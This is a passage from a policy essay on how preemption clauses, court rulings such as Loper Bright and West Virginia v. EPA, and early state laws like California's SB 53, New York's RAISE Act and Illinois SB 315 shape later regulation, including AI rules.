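The ban on required warnings in advertisements was due to expire on July 1, 1969, which forced Congress to look at the subject again, as Dickinson and Frazier would hope. Before then, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to end cigarette advertising on radio and television. Congress then banned that advertising and strengthened the packet warning in an act that President Nixon signed in April 1970. But the act also barred the states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette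 advertising or promotion. The old clause had stopped the states only from requiring statements, while the new one also stopped them from restricting where companies advertised and had no expiry date.

The preemption lasted 39 years. In 1999 Massachusetts banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. State officials argued that their concern was where children would see the advertisements, not what they said about health. In *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the federal act preempted the restrictions on cigarette advertising. It also struck down the restrictions on outdoor advertising of cigars and smokeless tobacco, which the act did not cover, because they violated freedom of speech. The cigarette restrictions might therefore have failed even without the preemption clause.

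The clause also gave companies some protection against lawsuits. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that smokers could not sue over the lack of stronger warnings in cigarette advertisements after 1969, but could still sue for fraud.

The states could still regulate other aspects of smoking. The federal acts did not cover where people could smoke, so the restrictions on smoking in government buildings and restaurants that Shipan and Volden counted spread in the same decades. States could also raise cigarette taxes. In a 1998 settlement with 46 states, the largest companies agreed to stop using billboards. The settlement gave the states much of what they could not get through regulation.

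In 2009 Congress put the Food and Drug Administration in charge of tobacco products and partly reversed the preemption clause. States and cities may now restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content. Providence, Rhode Island, banned cigarette discounts such as coupons, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2013. New York City required shops to display pictures of diseased organs beside their cigarettes, but an appeals court struck down the rule in 2012 because it interfered with the content of promotion.

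### Employee benefits and state health reform

Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) mainly to protect pensions. When the carmaker Studebaker closed its Indiana factory at the end of 1963, thousands of workers lost most or all of their promised pensions. ERISA set standards for how employers fund and manage pension plans. It also covered health benefits, but at first it had very few rules about what those benefits had to include.

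The preemption clause of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) displaces all state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan". States can still regulate insurance, but they can't regulate the health plan of an employer that pays its workers' medical bills itself instead of buying insurance. Many large employers do this. For years, states therefore couldn't tell these employers what health benefits to provide, and there was hardly any federal standard to rely on instead.

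In 2006 Maryland's legislature required private employers with more than 10,000 workers in the state to spend at least 8% of their payroll on health care or pay the state the difference. In practice the law affected only Walmart. It had enough support for the legislature to override the governor's veto, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2007. The court reasoned that any sensible employer would improve its health plan rather than pay the state, so the law would in effect have told Walmart how to run its plan.

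San Francisco adopted a similar measure in the same year, and it survived. Employers with at least 20 workers had to spend a minimum amount on health care for each hour worked, either through their own plans or by paying the city, which gave their workers access to a city health programme or to medical accounts. In 2008 a different appeals court upheld the measure because employers had a realistic way to comply without changing their plans. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. Careful drafting helped, but the city had to design its whole programme to avoid conflict with a clause in a pensions law.

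Hawaii passed a law in 1974, just before ERISA passed, requiring most employers to provide health insurance. Courts held that ERISA preempted this law too, and Congress gave Hawaii an exemption in 1983. But the exemption covers essentially the law as it stood in September 1974, and Congress declared that the exemption set no precedent for other states. Hawaii still generally limits what workers pay towards their own insurance to 1.5% of wages, the figure in the original law.

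The clause can even block state reporting requirements. To study costs, Vermont required health plans to report what they paid for medical treatment. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Supreme Court held 6–2 that the state could not require these reports from employers who funded their own plans. An AI law with an equally broad clause could stop a state from collecting bias test results, even if the federal law had no provisions on hiring.

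ERISA did not stop Congress from adding federal rules. Congress later amended the act to let workers keep their health coverage for a time after losing a job, and to protect mothers who had just given birth. The 2008 ban on genetic discrimination also amended ERISA, to cover employers' health plans. As with the chemicals law, Congress could add new federal rules to the statute while leaving its most contested clause in place.

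### Online platforms

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 also bars states from imposing liability that conflicts with this protection.

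Between 1996 and the end of 2025, Congress narrowed the protection only once. In 2018, the House voted 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2 to allow more lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of other bills, and in 2020 both Donald Trump and Joe Biden called for repeal. But many Republicans thought platforms removed too many posts, while many Democrats thought they removed too few. This is an example of the status quo bargaining described earlier, in which both sides dislike the present law but cannot agree on a replacement.

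### Preemption, burdens of proof and beneficiaries

| Law | Clause that blocked later rules | Example | Later change by Congress | Industry support for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Demanding tests for restricting a chemical | Most of the 1989 asbestos ban | 2016, but the evidence test remains | The chemical industry wanted relief from state laws |
| Cigarette acts of 1965 and 1970 | Preemption of state rules on advertising | Massachusetts' limits on outdoor advertising | 2009, but not for the content of advertising | Philip Morris, the largest company, supported it |
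| ERISA, 1974 | Preemption of state laws that "relate to" benefit plans | Maryland's health spending law | 1983, with an exemption for Hawaii | Large employers still defend the clause |
| Section 230, 1996 | Protection from liability, including under state law | Many lawsuits over users' posts | 2018, for sex trafficking only | The main internet trade group came to support it |

Preemption stops a state or city from regulating even if it has the votes and good evidence. A heavy burden of proof falls on the regulator, which can meet it with more staff, better data or a less ambitious rule. The burden may therefore be easier to overcome than preemption without new legislation, although the EPA's long retreat after 1991 shows that an agency may give up instead.

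Both kinds of clause last partly because those who benefit from them defend them. ERISA lets a company with workers in many states run one health plan for all of them, and large employers have a lobby group, the ERISA Industry Committee, that defends this arrangement. The three large changes in the table (2009, 2016 and 2018) all came after important companies decided they could accept a new law. This fits Coate and Morris's argument that people who have adapted to a policy will pay to keep it. But industry support may make any law easier for Congress to pass, whether or not an earlier law stands in the way.

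The chemicals case also suggests that weak preemption can make a law easier to correct. States could set their own rules, so companies faced many different ones and wanted Congress to reopen the statute. ERISA protected employers from differing state rules, so they had little reason to want a new law. A clause that keeps states out may remove the pressure that would otherwise lead to its repeal.

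The four laws give a rough estimate of *r*, the rate of correction in the pass-or-wait model. Counting only those three large changes, the clauses lasted 40, 39 and 22 years before Congress revised them, and ERISA's has lasted 52 so far. That is three corrections in 153 years, or about 2% a year. At that rate, with the original invented figures, a flawed law would be worth 43 and waiting would be worth 80. If a good law took 20 years to arrive, waiting would be worth 50, which is still slightly better. But the true average is probably higher than 2%, because these laws are well known for lasting so long, and Congress strengthened the EEOC after eight years.

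### Whether better drafting would have avoided the problem

A defender of early legislation can reply that these laws were just badly designed. Each one blocked later rules through specific wording that Congress could have avoided. A broad federal law doesn't have to stop the states from acting. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 left most state discrimination laws in force, and while the bill to protect gay workers was failing in Congress, 21 states passed similar protections, starting with Wisconsin in 1982.

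The House and Senate each first passed versions of ERISA that preempted state law only on subjects the federal law regulated. The committee that reconciled the two bills wrote a broader preemption clause shortly before the final votes. The House then approved the act 407 to 2 and the Senate 85 to 0. With majorities like these, Congress could probably have passed the pension protections without displacing so much state health law.

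It works less well for cigarettes. The industry accepted the 1965 act largely because of its preemption clause, so a version without the clause might have failed. But if Congress had passed nothing, the Federal Trade Commission's stronger warning might have taken effect, unless the companies had defeated it in court. For people who want strict rules, an early law can therefore be worse than no law if it blocks a stricter rule that is already on its way.

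The chemicals law is harder to judge. Two earlier attempts had stalled partly over cost, so its demanding tests may have helped it pass. If Rothschild is right about the asbestos ban, better wording would not have made up for the EPA's poor analysis. Krimsky (2017), in *The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation*, gives other reasons why the act achieved so little, including missing data and repeated lawsuits by companies, which could also have hampered a new statute with better wording.

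Clauses that block later rules, rather than early laws as such, are therefore to blame. These clauses are often ones an industry asks for in return for its support, and legislators who badly want a first law have a reason to agree. The industry also has a reason to offer the deal early, when states have few laws to lose.

### What the drafters could have known

Congress wrote the cigarette act partly to prevent other authorities from setting their own rules. One of the act's stated purposes is to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules on labelling and advertising.

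In the chemicals law, Congress chose a stricter test than courts normally apply to agency rules, so it could have expected more defeats in court. It could not easily have known how many chemicals it was exempting, because the EPA did not compile the first inventory until 1979. It also could not have known that officials would stop proposing bans after losing one case. An AI law that exempted models already in use would probably do less damage, since developers replace their leading models much faster than manufacturers replaced asbestos. Models that people can download and keep would be an exception.

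ERISA's drafters were thinking mainly about pensions. In 1974 many politicians also expected national health insurance soon, which would have made state health reforms less important. Congress did not pass it, and ERISA's preemption clause remained. Similarly, Congress passed Section 230 two years before Google was founded and eight years before Facebook was, so it could hardly have foreseen which companies the protection would help most.

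Drafters who cannot foresee such things can still notice that a clause reaches beyond the subject they have studied. ERISA's drafters noticed this at least in part, since the act required a congressional task force to study the effects of preempting state law. But the preemption clause stayed in force whatever the study found. Congress could have given the clause an expiry date, as it had done with part of the cigarette act nine years earlier.

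## Court rulings on using an old statute for a new problem

Even if an early law has no clause that blocks later rules, it may not help them pass, because a court may decide that it does not give the regulator the power a later rule needs. This matters most for rules that an agency issues without a new vote of the legislature, which are the easiest to make. Four Supreme Court decisions between 2000 and 2024 show how far a US agency can stretch an old statute to cover a new problem.

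### Cigarettes as drug delivery devices

The 1938 food and drug law defines a drug to include anything other than food that is "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For decades the FDA said this did not cover ordinary cigarettes. In August 1995 it proposed to regulate them and received more than 700,000 comments, a record for the agency.

The FDA issued its rule a year later. The agency reasoned that nicotine was a drug because it causes addiction and controls weight, and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. It considered these effects "intended" because any manufacturer could foresee them, and because companies' research showed that they had designed cigarettes to supply an active dose. The rule banned sales to people under 18, free samples and most vending machines, and limited most print advertisements to black-and-white text.

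The act's wording gave the FDA a respectable case, but the agency lost five to four in the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). The majority assumed for the sake of argument that cigarettes might fit the act's definition of a drug or device, but found that the rest of the act prevented the FDA from regulating them. The act requires drugs and devices to be safe for their intended use. Given the FDA's own finding that tobacco kills more than 400,000 Americans a year, the act would have required it to take cigarettes off the market. Yet Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. The dissenting justices thought the FDA could choose a milder remedy than a ban.

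The majority also considered that since 1965 Congress had repeatedly passed laws on cigarette labels and advertising, knowing that the FDA disclaimed any power over tobacco, and had rejected bills to grant the FDA that power. The cigarette acts stopped the states through their preemption clauses, but they counted against the FDA because of what they implied about Congress's intentions. A series of narrow laws can thus shrink the reach of an older, broader one.

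### Greenhouse gases as air pollutants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 was better worded to cover a new problem. Section 202 requires the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the agency's judgment, contributes to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The act's definition of an air pollutant covers almost any substance that enters the outside air.

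The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) traces the dispute to October 1999, when 19 organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. A year earlier, the EPA's chief lawyer had argued that the agency could regulate carbon dioxide. By 2003, under a new president, a new chief lawyer had concluded that it could not, and the EPA refused the petition. Massachusetts and 11 other states joined the challenge to that refusal. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act.

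The EPA had relied on the tobacco decision. The majority answered that limiting exhaust gases would not lead to a ban on cars, and that Congress's later climate laws, which mostly paid for research, did not conflict with emission standards. The EPA also argued that carmakers could cut carbon dioxide only by improving fuel economy, which Congress had already assigned to the Department of Transportation. The Court saw no reason the two agencies could not both have duties and coordinate them. An AI regulator would need a court to reach the same conclusion if it made rules on a subject that another agency already regulated.

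The Court required the EPA to decide by the act's own criteria but did not order it to regulate. In December 2009 the agency made its endangerment finding, which concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare and that vehicles contribute to them. It set the first standards for cars in 2010 and for heavier vehicles in 2011. A bill to cap national emissions passed the House in June 2009 but never reached a vote in the full Senate. This is the best evidence that an agency can use an old statute to act when a legislature is stuck. But more than ten years passed between the petition and the first standards, longer than Congress took to strengthen the EEOC.

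The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that "air pollutant" does not include greenhouse gases everywhere the term appears in the Clean Air Act. Greenhouse gases alone could not trigger the act's permit requirements for buildings and factories, because the requirements would then have applied to huge numbers of small sources that Congress never meant to cover.

### Coal plants and the "best system"

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base emission limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction" that has been adequately demonstrated. The agency had applied this provision to existing plants only a few times since 1970, and had always based the limits on ways a plant could run more cleanly.

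The Clean Power Plan of 2015 went further, counting three measures as part of the best system: burning coal more efficiently, moving generation from coal to gas, and moving it from both to renewables. The EPA projected that coal could supply 27% of the country's electricity by 2030, down from 38% in 2014. No existing coal plant could have met the limits through better equipment alone, so owners would have had to run their plants less, invest in cleaner generation elsewhere or buy emission credits.

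The Supreme Court halted the plan in 2016, before it took effect. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Court ruled 6–3 that the EPA had lacked the power to adopt it. Under what the Court calls the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of extraordinary economic and political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization". The Court set no numerical threshold for when a question becomes major. It noted that the EPA had found a sweeping power in a rarely used provision, that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme, and that the agency admitted it had no traditional expertise in electricity transmission. It also found the statute's word "system" too vague to provide clear authorization, calling it an "empty vessel" when taken out of context.

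In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that Congress uses broad words deliberately, because it knows it cannot foresee every problem and wants expert agencies to deal with new ones. This is the first-step view. Under the majority's doctrine, broad wording is least reliable for the largest problems, because the more important the new problem is, the clearer the old statute has to be, and legislators who did not foresee a problem will seldom have written clearly about it.

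*West Virginia* left the 2007 decision in place, and the EPA could still base limits on what an individual plant can do. The agency tried this in 2024, when it issued standards requiring coal plants and some gas plants to capture part of their carbon dioxide. By September 2026 it had repealed them (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*).

### Who decides what an unclear statute means

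From 1984 to 2024, agencies had an advantage in such disputes. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Supreme Court told judges to apply a statute's meaning where it was clear and otherwise to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the advantage agencies had under *Chevron*, which told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A federal fisheries law lets the government require fishing boats to carry observers, but does not say whether Atlantic herring boats must pay the observers' wages. The government read the law as allowing it to make them pay. Six justices used the dispute to overrule *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best, based on what it meant when Congress passed it, and reject an agency's reading that is reasonable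 but not the best.

A statute's words can cover new things without changing their meaning. For example, a 1970 law on "motor vehicles" would apply to electric cars. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can also deliberately give an agency discretion, such as by telling it to define a term or set "reasonable" standards. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Congress can write such discretion into a new AI law, but when it passed most older laws, it expected unclear wording to provide it.

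The ruling may also make some later rules last longer. *Chevron* allowed the EPA to read the same words one way under one president and another way under the next. If a court has decided which reading is best, a new administration can't simply substitute its own.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The Trump administration repealed the endangerment finding and every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles in February 2026, effective April 20. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) rests on three arguments. First, section 202 is best read as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. Second, climate policy is a major question that Congress never clearly assigned to the agency. Third, the standards are futile because ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level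 by less than the margin of measurement error.

The third argument reverses a judgment the agency made in 2009 from similar figures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA then found that American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, more than any country except China, the United States itself, Russia and India. The EPA considered that share enough to count as a contribution.

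The EPA had also proposed to argue that climate science was too uncertain, but dropped that argument from the final rule. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, if the courts agree that the EPA lacks authority, future administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the act. A repeal based on costs or scientific evidence would leave the next president free to reconsider.

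The 2007 decision is an obstacle for the EPA. The agency argues that even if a greenhouse gas is an "air pollutant", global warming is not the kind of "air pollution" that section 202 addresses. All five justices in the 2007 majority have since left the Court, so it may be more receptive to the agency if the case reaches it.

Health and environmental groups sued on the day the repeal was published. Massachusetts, 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments sued in March. On October 5, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal or to pause the case while the EPA considered requests to reconsider. It gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their briefs (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). The case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face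 Federal Court Tests*). The vehicle standards are gone for now, but no court has decided whether the EPA was right to remove them.

Rules that an agency makes alone are evidently easier both to adopt and to remove. In 2009, the EPA took about eight months to finalize its proposed finding, and it later took a little over six months to finalize the proposed repeal. If Congress had amended the act to name greenhouse gases, the standards might have taken longer to arrive, but removing the EPA's authority over those gases would have required another act of Congress.

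A case the Supreme Court heard on October 5 poses a further danger for the states. Communities in Colorado want oil companies to compensate them under state law for climate damage. The Justice Department supports the companies, arguing in part that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) describes how poorly this argument fits with the EPA's position that it has no power to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, thinks the repeal weakens the department's argument but does not destroy it, since the department can also rely on the Constitution.

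If the government won both cases, federal law would bar the communities' claims while the federal agency did nothing about vehicles. An AI law could produce the same gap, but its drafters could reduce the risk by displacing state law only where the regulator has issued a rule, much as Congress did for chemicals in 1976.

### Bias tests and energy reports under a catastrophic-risk law

Suppose Congress lets an AI regulator make rules to reduce "catastrophic risk" from frontier models, and defines that risk as many deaths or very large property damage from a single incident. California's SB 53 uses a similar definition.

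Hiring software that unfairly rejects 100,000 women does serious harm, but it does not kill anyone or destroy property. The regulator might argue that discrimination on that scale is itself a catastrophe, but it would then face the same problem as the FDA. If the law requires the regulator to keep catastrophically risky models off the market, treating bias as a catastrophe could force it to withdraw almost every model, since probably none is entirely free of bias. A court would also notice that Congress passed a law on job discrimination in 1964 and created a separate agency to enforce it. The regulator's rule would bind thousands of employers, and a court would probably strike it down even without the major questions doctrine.

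A much narrower rule might survive. The regulator could require frontier developers to test for various hidden tendencies, including treating men and women unequally, if it had evidence that such tests help reveal dangerous behaviour. But these tests would examine the developer's general model, not the employer's use of it, so a biased hiring product could still go unnoticed.

Energy reporting seems less related to catastrophe, but a limited version is easier to defend. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity, so reports of power use could help the regulator find a developer that had not declared a large training run. That purpose fits the statute, and a reporting duty costs little, so a court is unlikely to find that it raises a major question. The regulator could not use the same power to protect households from rising electricity bills, and it would risk a lawsuit if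 it demanded much more data than it needed to find training runs.

Shared staff or a shared list of companies determines how much money a later rule saves, but a court will ask a different question, namely whether the rule serves the purpose that Congress wrote down. Other wording would change the likely answers:

| The first law lets the regulator make rules on | Bias tests for hiring software | Energy reports from data centres |
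|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, defined by deaths or damage | Almost certainly not | Only to find undeclared training runs |
| Serious risks to the public from frontier models | Possibly for developers, but not for most employers | Doubtful if the aim is to protect the power supply |
| Any significant harm from AI systems | Arguable, but open to a major questions challenge | Arguable, and safer if the duty is only to report |
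| A list of subjects that includes hiring bias and energy use | Yes | Yes |

A power over "any significant harm" would be the broadest as written, but it would raise a constitutional objection because Congress must give agencies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. That objection rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935. The major questions doctrine is a greater threat to such a broad power.

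Listing the subjects is the safest choice in court, but it brings the second rule's opponents into the first fight.

Four Supreme Court cases provide little evidence of how often agencies succeed, since the Court mostly takes hard disputes and many small extensions never lead to a lawsuit. The FDA, for instance, has authorised more than a thousand AI-based medical devices under laws that Congress wrote with physical equipment in mind. Those laws plainly cover the job done by software that reads X-rays. A regulator of frontier AI could expect similar success if it extended a testing rule from one dangerous ability to another.

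### Giving an old agency a new task

After losing in court in 2000, the FDA had to wait for Congress to give it authority over tobacco. In June 2009 the Senate passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act by 79 votes to 17, and the House agreed by 307 to 97. The act removed the requirement that had defeated the earlier rule, so the FDA no longer has to decide whether cigarettes are safe. It may set standards "appropriate for the protection of the public health", but it may not ban cigarettes outright.

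The FDA needed a new law to regulate tobacco, but its earlier work helped. In 2009, Congress told it to reissue its 1996 rule with only limited changes, so a rule that had failed in court served as a draft 13 years later. The agency's existing staff and organisation saved less of the set-up cost, because the FDA had to create a new tobacco centre, funded by fees from tobacco companies.

The 2009 act also shows how to delegate later decisions more securely. It covered cigarettes and smokeless tobacco immediately and expressly let the FDA extend it to other tobacco products by rule. The FDA did so for electronic cigarettes and cigars in 2016, without a new vote in Congress. Some manufacturers then switched to nicotine that did not come from tobacco, which the act's definition did not cover. Congress had to change the definition in 2022 to include it.

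A frontier AI law could similarly let its regulator add new kinds of model by rule. That power would let the regulator keep up with changes in the technology but not regulate hiring, just as the FDA's power over new tobacco products does not let it regulate beer.

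## What has followed the first AI laws in the United States, Europe and China

Governments have made AI rules in different orders. American cities and states mostly passed narrow rules first and laws on frontier models later. The European Union put rules on hiring software and on the most capable models into a single act. China's internet regulator issued narrow rules one after another under older laws on cybersecurity and data. Most of these laws are too new to have had much effect on later ones, but the text that legislators copied from one to another is already easy to trace.

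### California's veto and SB 53

One California bill on frontier AI models failed before another became law. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, as the first US bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models. It would have made developers liable if their models caused or enabled "critical harms", required them to be able to shut a model down completely, and made cloud computing companies monitor customers who trained AI. It would also have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and asked a group of experts for advice on what to do instead.

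Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report before releasing a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have based them on the cost of computing, up to 30% of that cost for repeat violations.

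SB 53 left out SB 1047's liability, shutdown and audit clauses. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. But SB 53 kept other parts of SB 1047, including whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster, and Wiener now knew which clauses the governor and the companies would not accept. Under the first-step view, reusable text and knowledge of the opposition are two of the ways an early law saves later effort, but in California both came from a bill that never became law. A state without a frontier law may therefore still have a nearly successful bill to reuse, which makes it harder to measure what a law adds.

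An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its definitions. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend updates, and the legislature must vote to extend the law's coverage. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that the efficiency of AI training often doubles every 16 months. After four years at that rate, a developer could match a model at today's threshold with one eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. The foundation supports the law's light approach but is not confident that the department will persuade legislators to keep the threshold up to date.

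SB 53 may do more for later rules through the information it produces. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" because companies' disclosures will give legislators better evidence for the next law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The institute usually favours free markets, so its support suggests that this kind of first law can appeal to people who would resist a stricter one.

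Disclosures help later legislators only if someone can interpret them. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) points out that neither California nor New York has given officials a framework for analysing the reports they receive. California will begin publishing anonymised incident summaries in 2027, so its legislature has had little of this evidence so far.

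### The text spreads to New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law. At that point the New York bill was stricter than California's. It would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated with the sponsors to bring the bill closer to SB 53 and signed it in December.

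The final RAISE Act copies much of the Californian text, including most of the legislature's findings and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York added an office that receives companies' reports and can create new transparency requirements by regulation. This differs from the power that California's legislature removed from SB 53, which concerned the law's definitions.

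California's SB 53 made New York's RAISE Act easier to draft, and probably easier for Governor Hochul to sign, but it also gave her a weaker law to copy. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that she moved towards SB 53 because it looked less likely to provoke the industry, though she gave no public explanation. If she would otherwise have vetoed RAISE, SB 53 helped New York get a frontier AI law. But if she would have signed something close to the original bill, New York lost a ban on dangerous deployments because of SB 53.

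Illinois followed in 2026. Its House passed SB 315 unanimously and its Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely mirrors SB 53 and RAISE. But starting in 2028, Illinois also requires large developers to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

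Supporters of audits had failed several times before this. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained an audit clause. Legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks. New York also dropped the audit clause from its RAISE bill. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says this happened during negotiations after the legislature passed RAISE, but Phillips-Robins and Singer found no audit clause in the bill when they compared it with others in July 2025, so legislators had probably removed it earlier.

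The Illinois audit requirement is the best AI example so far of a legislature building on an earlier law. Its sponsors could copy text from two other states, so they did not have to reargue which developers to cover or what those developers should publish, and could concentrate on the audit. But the politics had changed too. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI suddenly changed its position and endorsed the shared state framework as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". CSIS adds that concern in Washington had grown after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it could find software vulnerabilities. Either change could have helped an audit clause pass even without the earlier laws.

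On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two more California laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, the register's standards for independence and transparency match existing AI safety laws. The Assembly had approved SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

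SB 813 became law within a year of SB 53, but that is weak evidence that SB 53 led to it. SB 813 created a separate chapter of the state's Government Code instead of amending SB 53, and Senator Jerry McNerney had introduced it in early 2025, before SB 53 passed. Newsom's expert group had also discussed outside evaluation in its June 2025 report, so both laws can be traced partly to the veto of SB 1047. At the signing, McNerney pointed to news that week about threats from the most powerful systems, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

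GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as apparently coordinated on purpose. If the same advocates planned all three, the order in which they passed is weak evidence that one caused the next, just as subsidies may come before a carbon price that a government had already planned. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* also connects state laws, arguing that the worst state ideas on AI are spreading rapidly to other states. That complaint depends on something like the first-step view, that an early law makes later ones easier to pass.

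Each addition to the frontier laws has stayed close to their original subject. Legislators have added auditors, an oversight office and a way to certify assessors, all of which help check how developers handle severe risks. None of these provisions regulates hiring software or electricity use. This pattern fits both Pierson's account of increasing returns and the shared-cost model.

### Hiring rules that came before frontier laws

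New York City passed a law much like the bias rule in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It did not rely on any frontier law for its text, its regulator or its votes. Local Law 144 requires employers who use software to screen applicants to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to tell candidates that they use the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

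The other states with frontier laws also regulated hiring software first. Illinois passed a law on AI analysis of video interviews in 2019, and in 2024 it amended its Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. California's Civil Rights Council completed rules on automated hiring decisions in June 2025 under the state's existing employment discrimination law. Those rules do not require employers to test their software for bias, but courts can consider whether they did.

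| Place | Rule on AI in hiring | Frontier or general AI law |
|---|---|---|
| New York | City audit law, 2021 | RAISE Act, December 2025 |
| Illinois | Video interview law, 2019, and discrimination amendment, 2024 | SB 315, July 2026 |
| California | Civil rights regulations, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
| Colorado | Law on AI discrimination, 2024, replaced in 2026 | None on frontier models |
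| European Union | Duties in the AI Act, 2024, not yet in effect | The same act |

None of these places adopted a frontier law first and a hiring rule later, so we cannot tell from them whether that order works. They do show that a hiring rule does not need a frontier law. Where an older statute helped, it was a broad civil rights law rather than an AI law. California's council could act without a new vote because legislators had long ago given it power over employment discrimination. Tokson and colleagues' argument depends on this kind of delegation.

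New York City's rule also shows the limits of passing a rule without enough enforcement. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used covered software, since the law lets employers judge for themselves whether their tools play a large enough part in a decision to be covered. An agency with expert staff might have got more employers to post audits, so a regulator could make such a rule work better even if the city did not need one to pass it.

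### Other narrow rules

Congress has also passed a narrow AI rule without a broad federal AI law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The House passed it 409 to 2. The existing Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, so Congress did not need to create a new regulator. The act passed easily because hardly anyone would defend the conduct it forbids, but a bias rule that burdens thousands of employers may not get the same support.

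On October 13, 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed laws to protect children, including ones on age verification and companion chatbots (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership*, 2025). The legislature had finished voting on all of these bills in September, before SB 53 became law. Any help they got from SB 53 must therefore have come from the campaign for it or from Newsom's wish to appear consistent, not from the statute.

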